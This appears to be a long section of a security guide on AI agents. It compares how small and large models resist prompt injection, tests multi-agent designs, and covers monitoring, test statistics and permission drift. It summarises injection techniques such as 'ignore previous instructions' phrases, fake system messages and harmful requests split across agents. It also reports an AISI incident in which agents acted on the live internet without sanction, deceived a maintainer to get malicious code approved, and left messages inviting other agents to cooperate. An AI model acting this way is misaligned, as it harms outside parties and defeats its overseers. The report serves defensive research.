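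The paper argues that small models have improved quickly and that agents use only a narrow part of what a large model can do. One 8-billion-parameter model, for example, outperformed GPT-4o at calling tools. The paper also argues that a small model trained on a single output format will make fewer formatting mistakes, which matters when ordinary software has to read the output. It estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and developers can fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job) in a few GPU-hours.

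These are arguments about usefulness and price. The paper comes closest to discussing security when it says that running a model locally gives "stronger data control". To replace a large model, it proposes logging the agent's calls, grouping them by task, and fine-tuning a small model for each group. Its criteria for choosing the small model are abilities, benchmark scores, licence and hardware needs, and don't include resistance to attack.

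The paper advises removing sensitive data from the logs before training, because the new model could otherwise leak it from one user's account to another. The logs may also include calls that an injection caused, and training on those would teach the model to obey the attacker.

The paper responds to the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. It argues that developers can fine-tune the small model for its task, and that agents break work into steps too simple to need deep understanding. This argument is stronger for ordinary tasks than for attacks. Finding the order number in an email is simple, but the email may also contain a plausible note from "the IT department", and the attacker decides how subtle to make it.

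Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, recommend small models as the default for agents but prefer large ones for safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions. In their design, a small model handles each request, and the system passes it to a large one if the small model has low confidence or its output fails a check. These checks mainly catch malformed or invalid calls. A payment to an attacker can be correctly formatted, and the model may have high confidence in it, so Sharma and Mehta add a second model or a person's approval for sensitive tools such as payments.

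### A competition with 13 models

Experiments can test whether smaller models are easier to hijack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the public competition mentioned earlier, in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. They succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

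In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, so these rates understate how often the agents took that action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

More capable models resisted attacks slightly better, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was −0.31 (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the data are compatible with anything from a strong protective effect (about −0.7) to a mild harmful one (about +0.3). Model family and training seemed to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

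Several things limit what this says about size:

- Capability is only a stand-in for size, which the developers of many of these models don't publish.
- The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In the Claude family, Opus (0.5%) did better than Sonnet (1.0%) and Haiku (1.3%), but Haiku was the only one of the three with reasoning switched on.
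- Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence. However, most models faced a similar number of attackers.
- Each attack had only one turn, so the results don't cover attackers who adapt to an agent's replies.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models took part, are among the authors.

The competition also offers evidence on Drexler's idea that independent systems could check each other. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. A second model from another company may therefore catch simple attacks, but it is a much less independent check against the best ones.

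### INFUSE and the effect of the harness

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as agents that work through a command line. Every agent had the same single tool, which ran one shell command at a time in an isolated container. The researchers planted instructions in places such as files and program output, and a language model judged whether the agent had followed them. Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average.

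The benchmark includes open models with published sizes:

| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate | Benign task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 29.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 22.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 18.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 13.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 10.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 25.7% | 67.5% |

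The larger model was safer in the Llama and Gemma families and less safe in the Qwen family. Some of these comparisons mix generations, since Qwen3 is newer than Qwen2.5. Only the Gemma 3 pair and the Qwen2.5 pair compare models from the same generation, and they gave opposite results.

GPT-5 was also easier to hijack (26.3%) than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%). GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job, carried them out, and then completed the user's task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

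The lowest rate in the study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut off many of the model's runs. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the figure as evidence of robustness. A separate check for concrete damage, such as stolen files, put the model's rate at 11.4%.

Results also depend on the harness. When the researchers replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, using the same models, only 22.4% worked again. Some would have failed even if rerun in the original harness, as with the 649 attack emails, so the change of harness doesn't explain the whole drop. But the models ranked differently by replay rate than by original vulnerability, so a ranking from one harness may not apply in another.

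### When larger models are easier to fool

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied the much narrower job of choosing the documents that best answer a search query. They added text to some documents telling the model to prefer them, and counted how often it changed its choice.

Larger models were generally easier to fool. Averaged across the tests, attacks on Gemma 3 succeeded 8% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter version and 35% against the 4-billion version. For Qwen3, the rate rose from 43% at 1.7 billion parameters to 84% at 32 billion, but the smallest version, with 0.6 billion, was an exception at 50%.

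The smallest Gemma model's low attack success rate isn't a good reason to choose it, because the model may simply be too poor at following instructions to follow an attacker's. Even without an attack, it ranked documents less than half as well as an ordinary keyword search (0.23 against 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Flan-T5 is more encouraging. Its 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 0.66 without an attack and about the same under attack, while the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 fell from 0.75 to between 0.14 and 0.25. Flan-T5 has a different architecture, which processes the whole input in both directions before writing anything. Yin and colleagues think this explains its resistance, but they didn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training. Flan-T5 also couldn't produce a valid answer when asked to rank a whole list at once.

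These models had no tools, and the study used only two kinds of attack text, so its results may not apply to agents.

When small models do use tools, a technical fault can make them look safe. *CapLite* (2026), which tests defences for agents that run on small models, describes an earlier defence that expected brackets around every tool call and removed the first and last characters. Small models often left the brackets out, so the defence removed part of the call itself and no tool ran. This fault stops attacks, but it also stops the agent from completing the user's task.

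### Why five trials can mislead

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, tested five models as controllers for a simulated robot that reads labels on objects. The correct label sent the robot to zone A, and three altered versions tried to send it to zone B. The table shows how often each version worked in 100 runs:

| Model | Parameters | Direct order to ignore earlier instructions | Fake system message | Fake template markers |
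|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3n | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Size didn't predict robustness. The 70-billion-parameter model was as vulnerable as the smallest one, while two models of intermediate size resisted the direct order. Those two may have learned to resist phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" without learning to resist planted commands in general.

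The attack on DeepSeek with the 61% success rate had appeared to work every time in the first five runs, which shows the danger of small samples. An attack with a true success rate of 61% will succeed in all five runs about one time in twelve. The 61% is also uncertain, because 15 of the 100 runs timed out and Dorzhiev counted them as failures. Among the runs that finished, the rate was about 72%.

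For four of the five models, every label worked either always or never, so 100 runs showed little more than one would have. Testing more labels would have been more informative, since a fourth might have reversed the order of the models. The study also tested only one model of each size, and the models came from different developers and ran partly on different hosting services, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

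### What the studies have in common

The results disagree partly because size has at least two opposing effects. A larger model is better at following instructions, including the attacker's, and better at completing an attack that takes several steps. In the seL4 experiment, for example, gpt-4o-mini often failed to follow through on planted instructions. But a larger model may be better at recognising an attack, especially if its developer has trained it to resist.

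A model's training can easily matter more to its security than its size. *RAISED* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, had low attack success on AgentDojo without added defences. Two other models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, differed substantially from each other. The gaps between undefended models in MultiAgentDojo are also weak evidence about the effect of size by themselves.

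*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) likewise found that model size had no meaningful effect on security. Reasoning before answering generally helped, but it made the smallest models less secure. The two most capable models in its comparison ranked only 8th and 14th for security.

On this evidence, a company shouldn't pick a model for its size in the hope that it will resist injection. A small model might be the most resistant candidate for a role, but the company would have to test it to find out.

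### What a small model offers and what it may lose

A company can run a small model on its own hardware, so customers' emails don't have to go to an outside model provider. This removes one place where they could leak. But running the model locally doesn't narrow the agent's permissions. An agent on an employee's laptop may have access to more files than one in a well-designed cloud sandbox, and the company is responsible for securing the laptop.

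Small models also make testing cheaper. If each run costs a twentieth as much, the same budget covers 2,000 attack attempts instead of 100. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, while zero in 2,000 lowers that limit to about 0.15%. This helps only if the company spends the savings on a wider range of attacks.

A small model may have fewer abilities for an attacker to misuse, and might be unable to write working malware or plan a long break-in. But in a business, most of the harm comes from the model's tools, and it can pay the wrong supplier with one tool call. The 3-billion-parameter Llama in INFUSE completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, yet it followed planted instructions in 29.9% of runs. The separate check found concrete damage in 16.2%.

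Using a fine-tuned or open model may reduce resistance to attack. Fine-tuning a model for a role changes its parameters, which can weaken its original safety training even if none of the new examples are harmful. A company that switches from a closed model to a downloaded open one may also lose protections it didn't know it had. *Breaking Agent Backbones* notes that tests of closed models measure the provider's whole system, which may include filters, while tests of open models measure only the model.

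Developers can train a small model to resist prompt injections, but it may then do less useful work. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to learn from its own failures. Attacks on the model then succeeded only 1.26% of the time on AgentDojo, but it completed only 37% of the legitimate tasks. A company would probably prefer a more useful model whose permissions block the same attacks.

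### The missing experiment

To find out whether specialised small models are easier to secure, researchers would have to give one the same tools and permissions as a general model, then attack both in the same role. Nobody appears to have published such a test. INFUSE gave all its models the same tool but didn't include one trained for a single role.

The nearest attempt is *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). It examines JATMO, a method that takes a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, and trains it to do one task. A model that has never learned to follow instructions in general should be less likely to follow an attacker's. The researchers trained three small base models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to summarise text and compared them with a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo trained for the same task. They found a trade-off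 between output quality and security.

This study supports trying a specialised model for the mail reader, which only has to turn text into a few fields. We can't infer from it how such a model would behave with tools, because the models in the study had none. We also can't infer what specialisation adds, because the models on both sides of the comparison were specialised.

### Choosing a model for a role

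Since model size is a poor guide, it makes sense to settle the role's permissions before comparing models. *SecureGARD* (2026) tested five models behind the same external controls, using the same AgentDojo tasks and attacks. No attack succeeded against any of them, but they completed between 23.4% and 61.4% of the legitimate tasks. With the controls fixed, the choice of model mainly affected how useful the agent was. The test covered only AgentDojo's attacks, so a company still needs to measure how easily each model can be steered.

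For each role, the comparison could go like this:

1. **Fix the entitlements.** Set the tools, argument limits, credentials and links to other agents, and enforce them outside the model. Every candidate gets the same ones.
2. **Collect tasks and attacks from the role itself.** For the mail reader, these would be real customer emails with the private details removed, plus emails with planted instructions. The attacks should target things the role can actually do, such as returning a false order number. It is better to use many different texts than to repeat a few.
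3. **Use the real harness and settings.** Reasoning settings, spending limits and time limits should match normal operation. The tester should also check that the harness can parse each model's tool calls and should count timeouts separately.
4. **Record three results.** These are benign task success, how often the model tried to follow an attack, and how often the attack caused harm despite the limits. The second number matters because a limit may later turn out to have a gap.
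5. **Reject models that can't do the job.** Among the rest, choose the one whose failures would do the least damage, and use cost to decide between close candidates.
6. **Test again after any change to the model.** Fine-tuning counts as a change, and so does a new version from the provider.

Testing each role separately is worth the effort because a model's weaknesses vary with the task. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when operating a screen but 8.9% when calling tools. *Breaking Agent Backbones* also found that a model's security depended on the type of task.

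The office assistant might use different models in different roles. Its mail reader returns only an order number and a request type, so an attacker who hijacks it can do little. A small local model could fill this role and would keep customers' mail inside the company. The reply agent writes to customers and can do more damage, so it may need the most attack-resistant model the company can afford. If attacks succeed too often against every candidate for a role, the company should remove some of the role's permissions or have a person approve its actions before trying a larger model.

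## Testing whether the division made the system safer

To find out whether dividing the work among narrow agents makes the system safer, a company has to compare the team with one general agent, using the same model for both. This differs from choosing a model, where the company keeps the design fixed and compares candidate models.

### A fair comparison

The general agent should run on the same model as the team, do the same tasks, and have every tool that the team's members have between them. Both should have the same limits on steps, time and spending, because extra steps give a system more chances to complete both tasks and attacks.

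A useful third version is a single agent under the same outside checks as the team, such as payment limits and approved recipients. If the team does no better than this agent, the checks are providing the protection and the division may be unnecessary.

Experiments on teams of agents often don't include a single agent for comparison. Paul and Nandy, for instance, tested their defences only on a team of six, so their results don't show whether one agent would have been safer.

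Dividing the work may make the system safer against some threats but more vulnerable to others, so each threat needs its own test. To test planted text, the tester assigns ordinary tasks and hides instructions in the emails or web pages the system will read. To test a malicious user, the tester makes the harmful request openly. To test a compromised agent, the tester replaces one agent at a time with a script that makes every harmful call the agent's permissions allow, much as Alhindi did in the seL4 experiment.

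In each test, the tester should record which attacks succeed, how much damage each one does, which benign tasks succeed, and which legitimate actions the system refuses (false denials). False denials should be counted separately because a legitimate task can also fail for other reasons, such as the model not being capable enough.

Measuring damage as well as success rate can change which system appears safer. Suppose attacks on a general agent succeed 10% of the time and each success causes a $10,000 loss, while attacks on a team of narrow agents succeed 20% of the time and each success causes a $500 loss. The team is easier to attack, but the average loss per attempt falls from $1,000 to $100. The tester should also report the largest single loss, which the average doesn't show.

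### Measuring the damage from a compromised agent

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measured damage in a simulated finance team of seven specialist agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once under attack, and scored the harm in each run from 0 to 1.

Attacks that made an agent report a false stock price succeeded 44% of the time, and attacks that made one redirect a transfer succeeded 42% of the time. They added similar amounts of harm. False prices raised the average harm score from 0 in clean runs to 0.05, and redirected transfers raised it from 0.11 to 0.17. Without the clean runs for comparison, redirecting transfers would have looked more than three times as damaging. Attacks that lowered a risk rating did much more damage because later agents relied on the rating. They succeeded 88% of the time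 and raised the score from 0.08 to 0.31.

The attacks that succeeded most often weren't the most damaging. Without a defence, attacks that corrupted information shared by several agents succeeded 70.7% of the time, with an average harm score of 0.33. Delayed attacks, including some that persisted in memory, succeeded less often (60.4%) but had a higher harm score (0.49).

Rahman and colleagues also measured how far an attack spreads by dividing the change in all the agents' behaviour by the change in the compromised agents' behaviour. With one compromised specialist and no defence, this ratio averaged 3.9. However, the ratio can't fall below 1, and ordinary variation in the other agents' wording raises it. Comparing pairs of runs without an attack would show how much of the ratio comes from this variation. The researchers tested only the team, so we can't tell from the ratio whether a compromised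 general agent would have done more harm.

Their best defence checks each specialist's finished work for contradictions. It cut the success rate of attacks through one compromised specialist from 58% to 25.3%, but its false denials meant that only 67.3% of legitimate requests got through, compared with 100% with no defence.

### Thirteen designs and a malicious user

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams when the user is the attacker. They adapted three benchmarks of harmful requests: BrowserART (misuse of a web browser, such as sending phishing emails), RedCode-Gen (requests for malicious code) and OS-Harm (misuse of a desktop computer). They tested 13 designs, one of them a single agent, with the same requests and available tools. None of the agents' prompts contained safety instructions, so any refusal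 came from the model's own training.

In the simplest teams, an orchestrator planned the work and one executor carried it out. A batch executor received the whole plan at once, while a stepwise executor received one action at a time. In other teams, the researchers divided the tools among two, three or four specialists. With four specialists on BrowserART, for example, one agent could only click, one only fill in forms, one only scroll and one only open pages.

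The tests also varied how four specialist agents communicated. In a star, every message goes through the orchestrator. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next in a fixed order. In a mesh, agents delegate to one another without an orchestrator.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o. "Harmful" is the share of harmful tasks the system completed, and "benign" is benign task success.

| Design | BrowserART: harmful | BrowserART: benign | RedCode-Gen: harmful | RedCode-Gen: benign | OS-Harm: harmful |
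|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| One executor, general plan | 5.0% | 83.3% | 14.4% | 60.0% | 2.3% |
| Batch executor, detailed plan | 5.0% | 92.9% | 23.1% | 56.0% | 4.5% |
| Stepwise executor | 3.0% | 92.9% | 25.0% | 70.0% | 2.3% |
| Two specialists, star | 38.0% | 95.2% | 25.6% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Three specialists, star | 27.0% | 97.6% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
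| Four specialists, star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists, chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists, mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% | 13.6% |

Of the 100 harmful tasks in BrowserART, a single agent completed 10%, a system with a batch executor completed 5%, and a system with two specialists completed 38%. With this few tasks, the drop to 5% could easily be chance, but the rise to 38% is too large to be.

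On RedCode-Gen, every team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent, but the teams' completion rate fell as the researchers added specialists, from 25.6% with two to 17.5% with four. Hagag and colleagues suggest the rate fell because several specialists could run Python, which may have given the team more chances to catch a harmful request. The fall is small enough that chance could also explain it.

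None of the three ways of connecting the agents was safest on every benchmark. The star was the least safe on BrowserART and the safest on RedCode-Gen, where the chain reached 42.5%. In that chain, one agent designs the program and others write, review and test it, so a harmful request may look like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents. The OS-Harm figures are less informative because there were only 44 harmful tasks, so the range from 4.5% to 15.9% is the difference between two tasks and seven.

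Success on benign tasks did not reveal the increased risk. On BrowserART, specialist teams arranged in a star completed slightly more benign tasks than the single agent, and the researchers describe them as becoming more capable and more vulnerable at once. But the gain was only one or two tasks out of 42, and on RedCode-Gen the same kind of team completed fewer benign tasks than the single agent. On OS-Harm, GPT-4o completed 2% of benign tasks alone and none in a team, so those results can't show how much division reduces performance.

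The effect also depended on the model. Using two specialists raised harmful-task completion on BrowserART from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL, from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B, and from 1% to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even a batch executor raised Qwen3-VL's rate to 23%, so the low rate with GPT-4o is a poor reason to recommend that design.

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of BrowserART's harmful tasks and 1.2% of RedCode-Gen's. On OS-Harm, it completed between 6.8% and 15.9%, depending on the design, compared with 11.4% on its own. These completion rates don't count partial harm. On BrowserART with a batch executor, GPT-5.4 took at least one harmful action in 28% of runs, compared with 3% on its own.

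Language models judged the outcomes, and the researchers corrected the errors they found. When they spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs, 7% of the checked logs had discrepancies, which they also corrected. Similar errors probably remain in the unchecked logs, which is another reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

### Why a team may miss a harmful request

In one BrowserART task, the user asks for an email that impersonates a vendor to get confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. In a team, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and message, and another to click "Send". Each specialist received only its own instruction, and none refused.

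Hagag and colleagues propose that an agent that sees only a fragment of a request may not recognise that the request is harmful. This is plausible, but it can't explain why refusals fell at the planning stage, where the orchestrator saw the whole request. The share of BrowserART requests refused at that stage fell from 75% for the single agent to 40% with two specialists. The orchestrator's prompt told it to choose the next specialist and write an instruction, which may have made it less likely to consider whether to do the task at all.

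Sharing more information also didn't reliably help. When every agent in the four-specialist star could read the team's full history of actions and reasoning, harmful-task completion on BrowserART rose from 31% to 33%. On RedCode-Gen, shared history raised the rate in the star from 17.5% to 23.8% but lowered it in the mesh from 20.6% to 15%. The study didn't isolate the cause, because dividing the work changed the agents' prompts and tools as well as what they could see. It also didn't test monitoring agents or indirect prompt injection.

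Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, came closer to isolating the cause. Their 300 tasks begin with innocent requests, and the danger comes from what the agent finds or does along the way, such as entering a password on a phishing page. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73% of the tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% when it operated the screen for a GPT-5 orchestrator. The results by task category imply a rate of about 91% with Sonnet in both roles, so the change of orchestrator doesn't explain the increase. Part of the increase may come from the step limits, which were 15 for Sonnet alone and up to 25 for the team.

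The researchers then took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but carried out in the team. They gave Sonnet, again working alone, either the user's original request or the orchestrator's complete list of subtasks. It caused harm in 27.9% of cases with the original request and 79.1% with the subtasks.

The researchers chose these tasks because the team had failed on them, so the effect is probably smaller on other tasks. But the experiment shows that wording alone can matter. Sonnet was given all the subtasks and still missed the danger. When the researchers had it reconstruct the user's request from the subtasks and a screenshot, then used that reconstruction as the instruction, the rate was 86.1%. This may also be why shared history helped Hagag's teams so little.

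### Why separation can stop injections but not a malicious user

The attackers here were in a different position from those in the experiment where splitting an agent into a reader and an actor stopped nearly every injection, so both sets of results can be right.

In the reader and actor experiment, the attacker was a stranger, and the agent that read the email had no tool for carrying out the attack, so it didn't have to recognise it. The attacker in Hagag's experiment was the user, whose requests the orchestrator was supposed to carry out. The team could do everything the single agent could, so the main protection was a model recognising the request as harmful and refusing it.

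The specialists' roles were also narrow in a way that does little to limit damage, because an agent that can only click can still press "Send" or "Delete". If the roles had been divided by what the agents' actions affect, and no agent had permission to email people outside the company, the team could not have sent a phishing email to an outsider, whether or not it recognised the email as phishing.

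Narrowing an agent's role limits both what it can do and what it can see. Seeing less helps protect the agent from planted instructions, because it can't obey a stranger's email that it never reads. But it can also keep the agent from understanding a task's purpose well enough to know that it should refuse.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports a similar benefit from separation in a simulated kitchen. When one model call planned for every robot, instructions planted in one robot's observations could affect the others. Using a separate call for each robot reduced attack success but didn't eliminate it. The researchers ran each attack only five times, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

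A designer could give the user's original words to every agent that takes consequential actions, while confining outside text to the agents that read it. The nearest test of this is Hagag's mesh, where agents could see the overall goal. On BrowserART, the mesh did much better than the star, at 7% against 31%, but slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. Seeing the goal may help, but the company still has to test whether its own agents refuse harmful requests.

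### Checking the request before dividing it

Another option is to check the whole request before the orchestrator splits it up. Ding and colleagues found some support for this in a test on 80 tasks. The orchestrator refused 5 of them when it assigned subtasks of at most two steps, and 15 when it handed over the whole job at once. Planning the job as a whole made the danger easier to recognise, but the orchestrator still didn't refuse most of the tasks.

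A single check can also refuse too much. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a list of kitchen chores that includes leaving an oven on with its door open. One earlier defence accepted the dangerous chore, while another refused the whole list, including a harmless request to put an oven mitt on the counter.

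Taheri and colleagues divide the instruction into parts but judge each part in the context of the whole. Their system also looks for parts that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and removes as few of them as it can. On 97 long instructions that the researchers wrote, no attack succeeded, and the system completed the safe part 83.5% of the time. This suggests checking both the whole request and its parts, though the evidence comes from robot planning.

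A check at the start of a task cannot detect a danger that appears later. In Ding's tasks, the request is harmless and the phishing page appears only during the work. Agents can also change their decisions partway through a task. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate phones and found that some accepted a harmful task at first but refused it later. Testers should therefore score complete runs, and companies should repeat the check before consequential actions.

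Repeated checks also wrongly refuse some legitimate tasks. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, a defence that reviews each action, on 50 of their hardest tasks. With one model, it cut attack success from 100% to 24%. But in a separate test, it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks (47%).

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors that follow an agent's work as it happens. Some of their roughly 6,200 transcripts contain planted instructions, and others contain a harmful request that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces. When a harmful run was paired with a harmless one, monitors that judged the agent's actions gave the harmful run a higher suspicion score in about 95% of pairs for split requests and 99% for planted instructions.

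However, for split requests, every monitor was poor at raising the alarm after the agent's first harmful step but before the attack was complete. An earlier alarm interrupts work when the agent has done nothing wrong, and a later one comes after data has already been stolen.

The researchers also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless ones, more than 99% of its alarms will be false. A company that blocked every flagged task would mostly block legitimate work.

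### What zero successes can rule out

When a test ends with no successes, a short calculation shows how high the true rate could still be. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the 649 attacks in Cheng and Tsao's experiment, this gives an upper bound of 0.46%. If the true success rate were any higher, all 649 attacks would fail less than 5% of the time. When the number of attempts is large, dividing 3 by it gives nearly the same answer.

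| Attempts with no successes | Upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 649 | 0.46% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Even at a rate of 0.46%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would probably succeed at least once.

The calculation assumes that the test attempts are independent, but benchmark cases often aren't. The 949 cases that Peters-Gill and colleagues ran per model, for example, shared only 35 attack goals. Treating the cases as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.3%. If cases with the same goal always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 35 attempts, and the limit would be about 8%. The correct limit is probably between these two, and using more varied attacks would narrow the range more than repeating the same ones.

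### Attackers who adapt

The upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. A real attacker can learn from a failed attack and try something else, so testing with a fixed set of attacks usually understates the risk.

In *ClawSafety* (2026), several designs for an email attack failed, and only the fifth generation worked consistently. If testing had stopped at an early version, the agent might have seemed safe. Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing system likewise stopped every attack until they tailored some attacks to it.

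An attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tried to make a small team of AI agents reveal a secret. A single request failed in all five trials, but repeating it up to 15 times worked in three out of five. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, and the model was an old one with 8 billion parameters.

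A fixed set of attacks can also favour a new design because nobody has tried to break it yet. Testers should develop attacks separately for each design, with the same time, number of attempts and knowledge of how the system works. When attacking a multi-agent design, they should try to get instructions past the reader agent's summary or spread a request over several agents.

Testers can then run the best attacks against each design several times, on tasks they didn't use while developing the attacks. They can calculate a confidence limit for the success rate in these final runs, but not for the search for attacks, because each attempt in the search depends on the ones before it. If they find no attack that works, they should report how many people tried, for how long and with how many attempts.

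## Keeping permissions narrow after deployment

A security test covers a system only as it was on the day of the test. Afterwards, developers add features, the provider updates the model, and someone gives an agent more access to solve an urgent problem. Unneeded permissions tend to stay because they don't interrupt any work, whereas people quickly notice a missing permission when a task fails.

### How access grows

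Nordic APIs' *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical finance platform with five agents, one of which writes quarterly audit reports. At launch, this agent can read financial records and cloud bills and write a summary. Over the next three months, its developers also let it read staff pay, read from an outside tax service and send email. Each addition has a sensible reason, but together they let the agent email staff salaries to people outside the company.

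The other four agents gain permissions in the same way, and the total rises from 13 to 47. At launch, the agent that monitors suppliers already reads supplier records, which can include a contract containing an attacker's text. It gets access to banking data in the first month and to email in the third, which completes Willison's lethal trifecta. Someone who reviewed only the third month's request would see a common request to send email.

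Permissions also grow after errors. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against expanding an agent's access whenever a service refuses a request, without checking whether the request was legitimate. Developers rarely remove the permissions they added. If the refused request came from an injection, the new permission lets the next attempt succeed.

An agent that works through an employee's account has all of the employee's access, including any left over from previous roles. If the employee becomes a manager, the agent gets a manager's access too. Access granted in an emergency can also remain after the emergency ends. An engineer might give a maintenance agent administrator rights during an outage and forget to remove them. A month later, other work may depend on those rights and would break if they were removed.

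An agent's authority can grow even when its permissions stay the same. In a purchasing scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation checks permissions only at launch, and other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. Whoever controls the purchasing agent can then influence the other agents.

### ServiceNow's salary test

In 2025, ServiceNow's security team tested a single AI agent that the company had built for routine HR requests and persuaded it to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes the test, based on an interview that Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, gave to *Analytics India Magazine*.

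Cross's account is inconsistent about the agent's access. The summary describes an agent with permission to read salaries, but the article mentions a function that could write to the pay database. The article's version makes more sense, because an agent with a read-only login can't change a record even if someone persuades it to try.

Removing that function would have prevented the change. If the agent's job was to answer questions about leave, it did not need the function. If the company also wanted help with pay changes, the agent could draft them for someone in HR to check and enter.

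### An open internet connection in a UK evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced a harder choice about access. In July 2026 it was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and deceived its maintainer to win approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

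Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44. These rates don't carry over to ordinary use because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and some task descriptions wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.

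Each agent worked alone, but the runs weren't fully separate. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The internet connection had become a link between agents that would not have appeared on a map of the links AISI intended.

The agents had internet access because AISI had given it to them for downloading tools, not because they broke out of their sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that an agent's access is broader than the authority people meant to give it. He contrasts it with cases where a model defeats the controls around it.

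AISI could have provided the necessary tools by installing them beforehand or offering read-only copies. A list of permitted websites would have been a weaker fix if it included a code-sharing site, because people use the same site to download tools and to submit code. Any of these limits would have made the test less realistic, because a human attacker has the whole internet and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the same conditions.

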